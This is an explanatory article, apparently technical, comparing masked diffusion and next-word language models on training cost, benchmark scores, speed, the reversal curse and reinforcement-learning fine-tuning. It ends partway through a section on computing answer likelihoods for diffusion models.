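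The order in which blanks are filled would make no difference to a perfect model that fills one at a time. An imperfect model can avoid its hardest predictions by filling the easiest blanks first. A simple rule is to fill the blank whose top candidate has the highest probability. This can go wrong if the model gives one digit in a Sudoku cell a probability of 0.50 and another 0.48, because the rule may select that cell even though the two digits are almost equally likely. Kim and colleagues instead fill the blank with the largest gap in probability between its two most likely candidates. They compared these rules on Sudoku and on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver combines clues to work out, for instance, who lives in which house. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

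| Model and order | Sudoku | Harder Sudoku | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word, not taught a solving order | 9.7 | not reported | 80.3 |
| Next-word, taught a solving order | 87.2 | 32.6 | 91.2 |
| Masked diffusion, random order | 6.9 | 3.6 | 76.9 |
| Masked diffusion, highest probability first | 18.5 | 9.4 | 98.5 |
| Masked diffusion, largest margin first | 89.5 | 49.9 | 98.3 |

All three Sudoku results for masked diffusion come from the same model, which had 6 million parameters, compared with 42 million for the next-word models. Changing only the order in which it filled the cells raised its score from 6.9% to 89.5%. The gain is so large partly because no fixed order suits every puzzle. Choosing the order also lowered the perplexity of English text written by a larger model, without making the text less varied. However, left to right is already a good order for most English text.

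### Writing in blocks

A program that writes in blocks from left to right can keep a key-value cache for the finished blocks, and it does not have to fix the length of the text in advance. *Block Diffusion* introduces models built for this, which apply the chain rule to whole blocks:

P(text) = P(block 1) × P(block 2 | block 1) × P(block 3 | blocks 1 and 2) × …

The model divides the text into blocks and fills the blanks within each block by masked diffusion. This is the same as next-word prediction if each block is one token long, and the same as ordinary masked diffusion if a single block covers the whole text.

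inclusionAI's *Block Diffusion*, a guide to the method, illustrates the attention pattern with blocks of four tokens. Positions 5 to 8 can draw on each other and on positions 1 to 4, but not on anything from position 9 onwards. The program can keep adding blocks until the text is complete.

Training is more complicated than for either of the simpler methods. The model needs a version of block 2 with blanks to learn to fill that block, and an intact version to learn to fill block 3. An ordinary training pass contains only one version of each block, so the program has to supply both.

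### LLaDA and the case for likelihood

In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), Nie, Zhu and colleagues tested masked diffusion at a much larger scale. They trained LLaDA, a transformer with 8 billion parameters and bidirectional attention, on 2.3 trillion tokens with the 1/*t* loss. They then fine-tuned it on 4.5 million prompt-answer pairs, hiding tokens only in the answers. They added end markers to the shorter answers in each batch, so LLaDA also learned where to stop. A user still sets a maximum length, but LLaDA can fill the unused space with end markers, which the program removes.

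The table compares LLaDA with Meta's Llama 3 8B, a next-word model of about the same size.

| Test | LLaDA, pretrained | Llama 3 8B, pretrained | LLaDA, fine-tuned | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 65.9 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 68.4 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 72.5 | 79.1 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Science questions (ARC-C) | 47.9 | 53.1 | 88.5 | 82.4 |
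| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 70.7 | 53.1 | 78.6 | 78.3 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 27.3 | 15.1 | 26.6 | 29.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 33.5 | 34.2 | 47.6 | 59.8 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 | 57.6 |
| Exam questions in Chinese (CMMLU) | 69.9 | 50.7 | not reported | not reported |

After pretraining, LLaDA scored higher than Llama on 8 of 15 tests and lower on 7. After fine-tuning, LLaDA scored higher on only 2 of 9, and it was far behind in programming. Meta had also trained the fine-tuned Llama with reinforcement learning, which LLaDA did not receive.

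The training data differed too. Llama 3 had trained on 15 trillion tokens, over six times as many as LLaDA, and Nie and colleagues suspect that differences in the quality and mix of the data explain LLaDA's strengths in mathematics and Chinese as well as its weaknesses elsewhere. For a fairer comparison, they also trained next-word models on LLaDA's data. Across six tests, the two kinds of model improved at a similar rate as computation increased. LLaDA was stronger on MMLU and GSM8K and weaker on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, though the gap on PIQA narrowed as the models grew. However, the larger models being compared differed slightly in size, and Nie and colleagues lacked the resources to train a next-word model with as much computation as the final LLaDA.

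"Large Language Diffusion Models" argues that large language models get their main abilities from learning the distribution of text by maximum likelihood, and that left-to-right prediction is only one way to do this. With unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect training, next-word prediction and the paper's version of masked-word prediction would both recover the true distribution. The paper also suggests that any good model of what follows a prompt should be able to follow instructions and learn from examples in the prompt.

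LLaDA can hold a conversation, follow instructions and learn from examples in a prompt, which is strong evidence that these abilities do not require training on left-to-right prediction. The evidence that they come from maximising likelihood is weaker. An earlier study of smaller models found that masked diffusion needed 16 times as much computation as next-word prediction to reach the same likelihood. Nie and colleagues reply that likelihood is only an indirect guide to performance on tasks, and that masked diffusion optimises a bound on the likelihood rather than the likelihood itself. This is reasonable, but it is in tension with the claim that maximising likelihood produces the abilities. A more direct test of that claim would compare LLaDA with an equally large model trained at BERT's fixed masking rate.

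LLaDA's usual way of generating text also departs from the theory. At each step, it picks the most probable token for each blank and keeps only the picks with the highest probabilities, so the result is not a random sample from the distribution that training fits to the data. The fine-tuned version can also write its answer one block at a time, from left to right.

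## How the two kinds of generator compare

Next-word models need far less computation than diffusion models to reach a given likelihood, and they still score somewhat higher on most tests at similar sizes. Diffusion models can write several times as fast when a chip serves only a few users. They may also learn more from a small collection of text used many times, but researchers disagree about whether next-word models could do the same.

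Some diffusion models learn to restore words that have been replaced with random tokens instead of blanks, a method called uniform-state diffusion. Given "The early spoon catches the worm", the model must work out both that "spoon" is wrong and which word belongs there. BERT's training included a little of this, replacing 1.5% of tokens with random ones. A random-token model can keep changing words it has already written, whereas a masked diffusion model normally keeps each word once it has filled the blank. Results from random-token models are therefore evidence about writing many words in parallel, not about masked-word prediction.

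### Likelihood for the same computation

Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained next-word models and three kinds of diffusion model on the same web text, with the same vocabulary and almost the same network. They set five compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. A given budget allows for a large model trained on little text or a small model trained on a lot, so they tried a range of sizes at each budget and estimated the lowest loss achievable.

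The loss fell at a similar rate for all the models as the computing budget grew, but it was always higher for the diffusion models. Masked diffusion needed about 16 times as much computation as next-word prediction to reach the same loss, as an earlier study had also found. A simpler training loss reduced the ratio to 14. At that ratio, a masked diffusion model trained with 10²⁰ operations reaches the same loss as a next-word model trained with about 7 × 10¹⁸, which is close to the smallest budget in the study.

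The simpler loss omits the weight of 1/*t*. The likelihood bound requires this weight, but it grows without limit as the masking rate *t* approaches zero. When *t* is 0.01, a text of 2,048 tokens has only about 20 blanks and each counts 100 times, so the update depends heavily on which tokens the program happened to hide. Sahoo and colleagues trained without the weight and restored it only to measure the finished models. The figure of about 12% in their introduction is the reduction from 16 to 14, although they present it as how close masked diffusion comes to next-word prediction.

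Some of the gap may come from the measurement, because the figure for a diffusion model is only an upper bound. Kim and colleagues found that a masked diffusion model predicts best from left to right, so scoring the masked diffusion models in that order would probably narrow the gap.

Masked diffusion also gets fewer predictions from each text, since it hides only half the tokens on average. In *LLaDA MoE v2*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) think this helps explain why their masked diffusion models learned best from large batches. At 10²⁰ operations, their formula gives a best batch size of 3.43 million tokens, while a published formula for next-word models gives 1.02 million, though the two formulas come from different data and networks. Halving the number of predictions cannot alone explain a fourteenfold difference in computation. Masked diffusion models probably also need more computation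 because they have more prediction tasks to learn.

The other two diffusion models in the study were Duo, which uses random tokens, and Eso-LM. Eso-LM uses blanks but applies causal attention to the words in a shuffled order, so it can keep an exact key-value cache. Sahoo and colleagues also trained a larger, 1.7-billion-parameter model of each kind on 2.1 trillion tokens. The table gives computation ratios for the smaller models and test scores for the larger ones.

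| Kind of model | Corruption | Computation to match next-word loss | Average of six multiple-choice tests | School mathematics (GSM8K), after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word | None | 1 | 56.9 | 62.9 |
| Masked diffusion | Blanks | 14 | 46.9 | 58.8 |
| Duo | Random tokens | 23 | 47.1 | 65.8 |
| Eso-LM | Blanks | 32 | 41.1 | 33.4 |

Duo, another kind of diffusion model, needed far more computation than masked diffusion to reach the same loss, yet it did equally well on the multiple-choice tests and better on GSM8K. From results like these, Sahoo and colleagues warn that perplexity can be a misleading way to compare different kinds of diffusion model, because each kind has its own bound on the likelihood and one bound may be looser than another.

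The warning applies less to the comparison with next-word prediction. The next-word model had the best likelihood and came first on all six multiple-choice tests, by about 10 points on average. Duo beat it by 2.9 points on GSM8K, but with 1,319 problems, that lead could be due to chance. All the models wrote from left to right, one token at a time, on that test, so the scores do not measure how well any of them writes in parallel.

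The multiple-choice gap may also depend on how the researchers computed each answer's probability, since left-to-right scoring raised LLaDA's average by about 4 points in the tests by Turok and colleagues.

### Learning from scarce text

Developers can run out of good text before they run out of computation. A developer with plenty of chips but little text in a particular programming language, for example, has to train on the same text repeatedly.

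Masked diffusion makes repeated passes over the same text more varied. With next-word prediction, every pass through "The early bird catches the worm" gives the model the same six exercises. With masked diffusion, the model may have to predict any of the six words with any combination of the other five visible. Each word has 32 such combinations, which makes 192 different exercises. A passage of ordinary length has so many that the model almost never gets the same set of blanks twice.

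*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) tests whether this variety helps, using hundreds of models. Next-word models did better with little computation, but they soon stopped improving. Earlier research had found that training them on the same text up to four times is nearly as good as using fresh text, but that further repetition helps less. The diffusion models kept improving for many more passes and eventually overtook the next-word models. The best diffusion model also did better than the best next-word model on a range of language tasks.

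Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same crossover. It came later when there was more or better text, and earlier when the models were larger. In their largest experiment, two models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 passes, or 1.5 trillion tokens, and the diffusion model ended up ahead. Another diffusion model, with 1 billion parameters, trained for many passes on only 1 billion tokens of ordinary text. It scored over 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, and over 33% on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%.

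Researchers disagree about the cause. Ni and colleagues credit prediction in any order, the extra computation that diffusion uses on each text, and the variety that random masking creates. When they added noise to the inputs or parameters of next-word models, it helped but did not close the gap.

*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to token dropout, randomly removing some of the tokens that the model would otherwise use as context. This makes it harder for a model to memorise a text. Masked diffusion drops tokens automatically, but a developer can add token dropout to next-word training as well. In these experiments, next-word models trained with dropout and weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero, matched or beat diffusion models.

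The two studies therefore disagree about whether noise is enough. They may have used different kinds or amounts of it, and the results of such methods often depend on careful tuning. If dropout is enough, a developer short of text need not give up next-word prediction. By contrast, *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026), an essay, speculates that a model going through a text for the hundredth time can learn more from predicting its words out of order, and that this advantage should hold generally when data are scarce. It adds that the trained model might still write best in the normal order.

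The benefit requires extra computation in either case. A hundred and fifty passes over 10 billion tokens take as much computation as one pass over 1.5 trillion, and fresh text of the same quality is the better choice where it exists. Sahoo and colleagues deliberately used a large enough collection of text to avoid this problem, so their experiments apply to cases where fresh text is available.

### Large diffusion models on tests

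The largest diffusion models with published details have tens of billions of parameters or more. Ant Group and several Chinese universities built LLaDA2.0 and LLaDA MoE v2, Google DeepMind built DiffusionGemma, and the start-up Inception built Mercury 2.5.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Starting point | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA2.0-flash | December 2025 | 100 billion | Ling-flash-2.0, a next-word model | Blanks |
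| DiffusionGemma | June 2026 | 25 billion | Gemma 4, a next-word model | Random tokens |
| LLaDA MoE v2 | August 2026 | 30 billion | Trained from scratch | Blanks |
| Mercury 2.5 | September 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Two of these models started out as next-word models. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLaDA2.0* that switching objectives directly tends to make training unstable and destroy much of what the model has learned. They made the change gradually, first treating the next-word model as a block diffusion model with blocks of one token. They increased the block size to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096 tokens, trained for a long time at that size, and then reduced it again. The finished model writes blocks of 32 tokens from left to right.

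LLaDA2.0-flash averaged 73.2 on 47 tests, compared with 72.2 for the Ling model it was converted from and 73.6 for Qwen3-30B, another next-word model. A smaller version with 16 billion parameters averaged 64.3, against 65.8 for its Ling counterpart. The conversion therefore changed average scores little, but some individual scores changed much more. On HumanEval, a programming test, LLaDA2.0-flash scored 94.5 and Ling 86.0. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 62.0 and Ling 67.1. LLaDA2.0 also had its own fine-tuning, so its lead in programming may come from the fine-tuning data and not from diffusion.

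LLaDA2.0 also scored lower than Ling on ZebraLogic, 82.3 to 87.6. This is surprising because small masked diffusion models had beaten next-word models on similar puzzles in experiments by Kim and colleagues. Those small models could start anywhere in the puzzle, while LLaDA2.0 can fill in tokens out of order only within a block of 32.

LLaDA MoE v2 is a better test of masked-word prediction, because it was trained without the help of an earlier next-word model. Zhu and colleagues trained it on 23.5 trillion tokens and compared it with a Qwen3 model of the same size. Both models have 30 billion parameters and use about 3 billion of them for each token. Before fine-tuning, LLaDA MoE v2 scored lower than Qwen3 on 14 of 15 tests, with an average of 58.6 against 64.4. After fine-tuning, it scored lower on 7 of 8 tests.

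Qwen3 had trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 50% more, and had also had reinforcement learning after pretraining. A six-point gap under those conditions is compatible with the fourteenfold difference in computation that Sahoo and colleagues measured, although it looks small by comparison. Loss falls slowly as computation grows, so a model that is only slightly behind can still need many times the computation to catch up.

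Zhu and colleagues also tested SDAR Sci, a diffusion model that other researchers had made from Qwen3 with about 1 trillion tokens of further training. It averaged 54.8, less than LLaDA MoE v2. Conversion takes little compute, but a converted model can lose some abilities and keep others. SDAR Sci scored 82.7 on MMLU, a test of knowledge, against Qwen3's 81.4, but only 33.5 on HumanEval, a test of coding, against Qwen3's 52.4.

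### One model that writes both ways

DiffusionGemma allows a closer comparison, because the same parameters can write one token at a time or in parallel. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google DeepMind made it from the finished Gemma 4 model, using less than 10% as many training tokens as Gemma 4. The table compares DiffusionGemma's two ways of writing with each other and with Gemma 4. All three wrote out their reasoning before answering. The average leaves out a programming rating not on a scale of 0 to 100, and a test in which DiffusionGemma often failed to mark the end of its reasoning.

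| Test | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | DiffusionGemma, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Difficult reasoning (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) | 64.8 | 59.1 | 47.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| Average of 18 tests | 82.1 | 78.2 | 73.8 |

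DiffusionGemma lost about 8 points on average. About half of that loss remained when it wrote one token at a time, so the conversion had done some harm. Parallel writing accounted for the rest. The loss was negligible on easy school mathematics but reached 19 points on the AIME competition problems, and parallel writing accounted for 15 of those points.

Answer length may explain part of this gap, since longer reasoning usually helps on hard problems. On seven of the tests, Gemma 4 wrote about 7,200 tokens per answer, while DiffusionGemma wrote about 5,200 when writing one token at a time and 4,000 in parallel. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* also attributes the gap to the short retraining, to a second training stage aimed at speed, and to design choices inherited from Gemma 4 that may not suit diffusion. A model designed for diffusion from the start might therefore have a smaller gap.

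Writing in parallel can also help a model correct an early mistake. Google DeepMind asked both models to solve 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², giving the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 had to choose its answer before doing the working. It wrote −1, worked through the steps, found −25 and added a correction. DiffusionGemma's first draft also had −1, but the model was drafting the working at the same time, and it changed the answer to −15 in the next step and later to −25, before the user saw anything. This is only one example, and a next-word model avoids the problem if it can write the working first.

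### Speed and what it costs

In the study by Sahoo and colleagues, small next-word models wrote the best text but were the slowest. At higher speeds, either Duo or Eso-LM wrote the best text. Ordinary masked diffusion had the best likelihood of the three diffusion models but did not write the best text at any speed.

On four tests of programming and reasoning, a large masked diffusion model, LLaDA2.0-flash, nevertheless wrote faster than two next-word models, at 383 tokens a second compared with 237 and 256. The program fills a blank when the model gives its choice a probability above 0.95, so a more confident model fills more blanks per step. Bie and colleagues trained one version to be more certain of predictions it already got right, which raised the speed to 535 tokens a second.

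Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 increased the number of positions the smaller LLaDA2.0 filled per pass by 30%, from 2.55 to 3.31 of the 32 in a block. But its score on a selection of tests fell from 70.2 to 67.9.

DiffusionGemma starts with 256 random tokens and predicts a replacement for every one of them at each step. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes how tokens that come to look unlikely turn back into random ones, so the model can correct earlier mistakes. The program accepts the most certain predictions first and stops when their combined uncertainty, measured as entropy, reaches a small limit. This limits the error from predicting words independently, because the total correlation of a group of words cannot exceed the sum of their separate entropies. Two words as uncertain as "New" and "York" after "I flew to" would exceed the limit, so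 the program would not accept both in the same step.

DiffusionGemma finishes a block in about 12 steps on average, or roughly 20 tokens per step. On one Nvidia H100 chip, a step takes 13.6 milliseconds, which gives about 1,460 tokens a second. Gemma 4 takes about 4.9 milliseconds per token, or 204 tokens a second. A fairer comparison is with Gemma 4 using speculative decoding, in which a small helper model drafts a few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. That reaches 303 tokens a second, so DiffusionGemma is nearly five times as fast. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) announced the model in June in *DiffusionGemma* and gave the gain as up to four times.

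The speed depends on the task, because the program stops early when the predictions are confident and no longer change. DiffusionGemma wrote about 1,870 tokens a second on GSM8K but only 950 on difficult programming problems. Speed also depends on the second stage of training, which rewarded good answers and taught the model to finish in fewer steps. Before that stage, the model produced about 5 tokens per pass and often got stuck repeating itself when limited to 48 steps. The final version still occasionally repeats a word, as in "the the the".

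Comparisons between laboratories are less reliable. Google DeepMind measured 375 tokens a second for LLaDA 2.1, a later version of LLaDA2.0, on eight newer chips. In the same tests, LLaDA 2.1 scored 45.0 on GSM8K, whereas Bie and colleagues had reported 96.1 for LLaDA2.0. Such a large drop suggests the fast setting Google DeepMind chose, or some other detail of the test, did not suit the model.

Reported speeds for Mercury also differ. Inception reported 1,009 tokens a second for Mercury 2 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*. Google DeepMind measured about 600 through the public service. At that speed, Mercury 2 scored higher than Gemma 4 on AIME (91.7 against 88.3) and lower on GPQA Diamond (75.2 against 82.3). So a diffusion model can compete with a good next-word model on hard problems,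 but we can't tell how much computation that took without knowing Mercury's size.

In *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, Inception's chief executive, Ermon, gives the model's speed as 1,107 tokens a second. He calls it the largest diffusion language model ever trained, to the company's knowledge, and says it is 40% more intelligent than Mercury 2. He compares its quality with that of GPT-5.6 Luna at a low setting, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic designed these models to be cheap, and each company has stronger ones.

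Most of these speeds apply to a chip that serves one user. In that case, a next-word model spends most of its time moving parameters out of memory, and DiffusionGemma can use that time to process 256 positions. This advantage shrinks as more users share the chip. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemma 4 with speculative decoding overtook DiffusionGemma in total text output at around 32 simultaneous requests. Google DeepMind had not yet optimised DiffusionGemma for large batches, so the crossover may move, but DiffusionGemma will still need more arithmetic per token.

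## What the choice means for the signals that train large language models

Next-word prediction trains a model to imitate text, not to be right or helpful. It also trains the model to predict in only one direction, so the model can learn a fact and fail to recall it the other way round. Developers can correct this by rearranging the training text. To make answers more accurate and helpful, they often use reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers and requires the log-probability of each one. A next-word model computes this number exactly in a single pass, while a masked diffusion model has to estimate it or run the network many times.

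### What the loss rewards

Language models learn to predict what people would write rather than what is true, as Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) note in *The Reversal Curse*. Suppose many passages in the training data begin the same way, and 70% go on to repeat a popular myth while 30% give the correct fact. If each continuation is a single token, the lowest possible average loss at this point is 0.61, which a model reaches by giving the myth a probability of 0.7. A model that gave the correct fact a probability of 0.9 would have an average loss of 1.64.

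The loss also doesn't depend on how much a mistake matters. If a model gives the correct number in a medical dose a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The loss is also 2.30 if the next word in the text is "big" and the model gives it a probability of 0.1, even if "large" would have done just as well.

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) point out in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* that accurate training text would not fully solve the problem, because a model can still make up a continuation that merely sounds plausible. Removing all the bad text also leaves the model with no practice at continuing well from a bad beginning, such as an abusive message from a user.

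Masked-word prediction has the same limitations, since its correct answer is also whatever word the writer used.

### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about fictitious people. Some facts gave the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others gave the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". There were 30 facts of each kind, each in 30 wordings that kept the same order. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, to help the model learn that such statements can be reversed. The table shows the percentage of new questions the model answered correctly.

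| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

When the model had learned a fact with the name first and was then prompted with the description, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data. Berglund and colleagues call this the reversal curse, and it persisted across model sizes, with a larger dataset and under different training settings. But models can reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so the failure comes from what they learn from training text rather than from an inability to follow the logic.

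The order of prediction helps explain the result. When a sentence starts with "Daphne Barrington", training teaches the model to predict the film from the name. The model predicts the name before the film appears, so the sentence doesn't teach it to predict the name from the film. The chain rule gives this sentence a probability, but the reversed statement is a different text with its own probability. Still, people often state the same fact both ways, so a model that generalised well from its training data would give the reversed statement a higher probability too.

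The effect also seems to occur with real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the contents of GPT-4's training data are unknown and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid giving information about private individuals. However, Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent.

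*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) traces part of the problem to the training objective. It compares Llama with GLM, a model that learned to fill in missing passages. On a reversed task, GLM answered about 80% of the questions correctly, while Llama answered none. Fine-tuning Llama with bidirectional attention and blanks to fill in raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

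A developer can also keep next-word prediction and change the training text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train a model on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. Names keep their internal order, so the example above becomes "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". Models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models given the same amount of computation. The researchers expect the curse to persist in ordinary models even if they are trained on the whole internet, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order.

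Masked diffusion models are trained to predict text in both directions. Nie and colleagues tested one of these models, LLaDA, on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems, asking it for either the next line or the previous one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9 | 38.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8 | 42.4 |

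LLaDA's two scores are close mainly because it was much worse at giving the next line, which may reflect its smaller training set. Its lead over GPT-4o on previous lines is probably real, but its lead over Qwen2.5 is only 4.4 points and could be due to chance. The test therefore shows that LLaDA is more balanced between the two directions, but not that it recalls the poems better.

### Filling gaps from left to right

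Programmers often add code in the middle of a file, where the lines below the cursor matter as much as those above it. Fill-in-the-middle training prepares a next-word model for this by cutting some of the training documents into three parts at random points and moving the middle part to the end.

"The early bird catches the worm" might be split into "The early", "bird catches" and "the worm". The model then reads "The early", "the worm" and "bird catches", with a marker before each part to show where it belongs. It still predicts each token from those before it, but by the time it predicts "bird", it has read both sides of the gap. It also learns to write an end marker, so it can determine how long the missing passage should be.

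*Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (Bavarian et al., OpenAI, 2022) found that a model can train on a large share of rearranged documents without getting worse at ordinary left-to-right writing. Many programming models, including Code Llama and Qwen2.5-Coder, now train this way.

On a test of filling in missing code, Nie and colleagues report 73.8% for LLaDA, a masked diffusion model, and 73.3% for Llama 3 8B, a next-word model. The scores are close even though masked diffusion models are trained to fill gaps.

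### Predicting several words ahead

In multi-token prediction, a model learns to predict several upcoming tokens from each position. After "The early", for instance, it might predict "bird", "catches" and "the", each with its own loss. The extra predictions train the model to account for words further ahead, which helped with path-finding tasks in experiments by Huang, Zhou and colleagues.

Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta tested multi-token prediction on ordinary models in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024). Their 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems on HumanEval, a programming test, than a comparable next-word model.

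After training, the developer can drop the additional predictions and have the model write one token at a time as usual. The developer can also keep them to speed up writing, because the model can draft several tokens and then check them in one pass. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its DeepSeek-V3 model (2024) to predict one additional token. According to its technical report, the model confirmed 85% to 90% of the drafted tokens, which made it about 1.8 times as fast.

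### Training one model on both tasks

In *GPT or BERT*, Charpentier and Samuel (2024) trained a single network on both next-word and masked-word prediction. GPT normally predicts a token from the position before it, while BERT predicts a masked token from the masked position itself. They moved the masked-word prediction one position to the left, so that the network makes both kinds of prediction from the position before the token. Switching between the tasks then requires only a different input and attention pattern, with no new parameters.

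They trained small models for the BabyLM Challenge, a competition in which models learn from at most 100 million words. Their main model had 119 million parameters and scored 81.5 on language-understanding tests. An earlier masked-word model with a similar design scored 77.9, but the two models had also trained on different mixes of texts.

A cleaner test varied only the share of training spent on each task. Among models that, like GPT, used causal attention and so could read in only one direction, the best had spent half or a quarter of their training on next-word prediction and the rest on masked-word prediction. Among models that could read in both directions, those trained mostly or only on masked-word prediction did best.

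The final model used next-word prediction for only a sixteenth of its training. It could write grammatical text, but with little sense or variety. One sample reads, "One of the most famous indigenous groups in Brazil is the Brazilian people." The training set was tiny compared with GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, so these results do not show whether the mixture would help a large model.

### Rewarding a whole answer

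After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. The model learns to predict each token of the answer with cross-entropy loss, the same objective as in pretraining. Developers can fine-tune a masked diffusion model on the same data by masking tokens in the answer and training the model to fill them in. But someone has to write the answers, and the loss doesn't account for one answer being better than another.

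Reinforcement learning can use such judgements. The model writes an answer *x* to a prompt *c*, and a program gives the answer a score, the reward R. The reward may come from a rule that checks the result of a calculation, or from another model that has learned what people prefer. Training aims to raise the average reward. Raajesh, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models*, give the standard formula, known as the policy gradient:

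gradient of average reward = average over answers of R(c, x) × gradient of log π(x | c)

Here π(x | c) is the probability that the model writes *x* in reply to *c*, and the gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters. The logarithm lets us estimate the gradient from samples. Computing it directly would mean summing R times the gradient of π over all possible answers, and there are far too many. But the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, so the sum becomes the average of R times the gradient of log π over answers the model writes.

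By the chain rule, a next-word model has the log-probability of an answer as a sum over its tokens:

log π(x | c) = log π(x₁ | c) + log π(x₂ | c, x₁) + … + log π(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

One pass through the network gives all the terms.

Take the language of "birds", "sing" and "loudly" again, and suppose the model writes "birds sing" followed by the end marker. The three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, so the log-probability of the whole sequence is −0.973. If the reward is 1, the formula raises the score of each chosen token by 1 − p, where p is its probability, and lowers the score of the only alternative at that step by the same amount.

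| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| birds | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.917 |
| sing | 0.7 | +0.3 | 0.810 |
| end marker | 0.6 | +0.4 | 0.770 |
| Whole answer | 0.378 | | 0.571 |

A single reward for the whole answer has changed all three predictions, with the largest change in the least certain one. Training a real network would use smaller steps, and each step would also change the predictions for other texts, because the same parameters produce them all.

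With a reward of 0, this formula would change nothing, so the model would not learn directly from its failures. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, therefore has the model write several answers to each prompt. The version in *d1* (Zhao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If two of four answers are correct, the correct ones count as +0.5 and the wrong ones as −0.5, so training makes the wrong ones less likely.

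Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already writes occasionally, so it depends heavily on pretraining. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) illustrates this by training a small transformer to determine whether a string of 50 binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. The training text included a few long worked solutions. Throughout next-word training, accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. It began to rise as soon as reinforcement learning started, and the model's answers became longer. The model had learned from next-word training to write worked solutions about as rarely as they occurred in the text, and reinforcement learning made them common by rewarding correct answers.

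*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that, in models that learned chess from records of human games, the next-word loss after pretraining predicted how well a model would solve chess puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster.

### Staying close to the original model

A model that only pursues reward may drift into strange text that happens to score well. GRPO as Zhao and colleagues describe it therefore subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current model and a reference model, usually the one from which training started:

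penalty = β × average over answers of log [π(x | c) / π_ref(x | c)]

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the probability of "birds sing" rose from 0.378 to 0.571, so this answer contributes ln(0.571 / 0.378), or 0.41, to the average. This calculation also requires the log-probability of a whole answer, but under two models.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same ratios but does not need a numerical reward. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model preferred one to the other:

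loss = −log σ(β × [log π(good)/π_ref(good) − log π(bad)/π_ref(bad)])

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose "birds sing" is the better answer and "sing" the worse one. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. The update in the table above also lowers the probability of "sing" from 0.05 to about 0.042. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.664. Further training would keep widening the gap between the two answers.

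### Why this is harder for masked diffusion

A masked diffusion model can fill the blanks in different orders, so the probability of an answer is a sum over all possible orders. If the model fills one blank at a time, a 256-token answer has more than 10⁵⁰⁶ of them.

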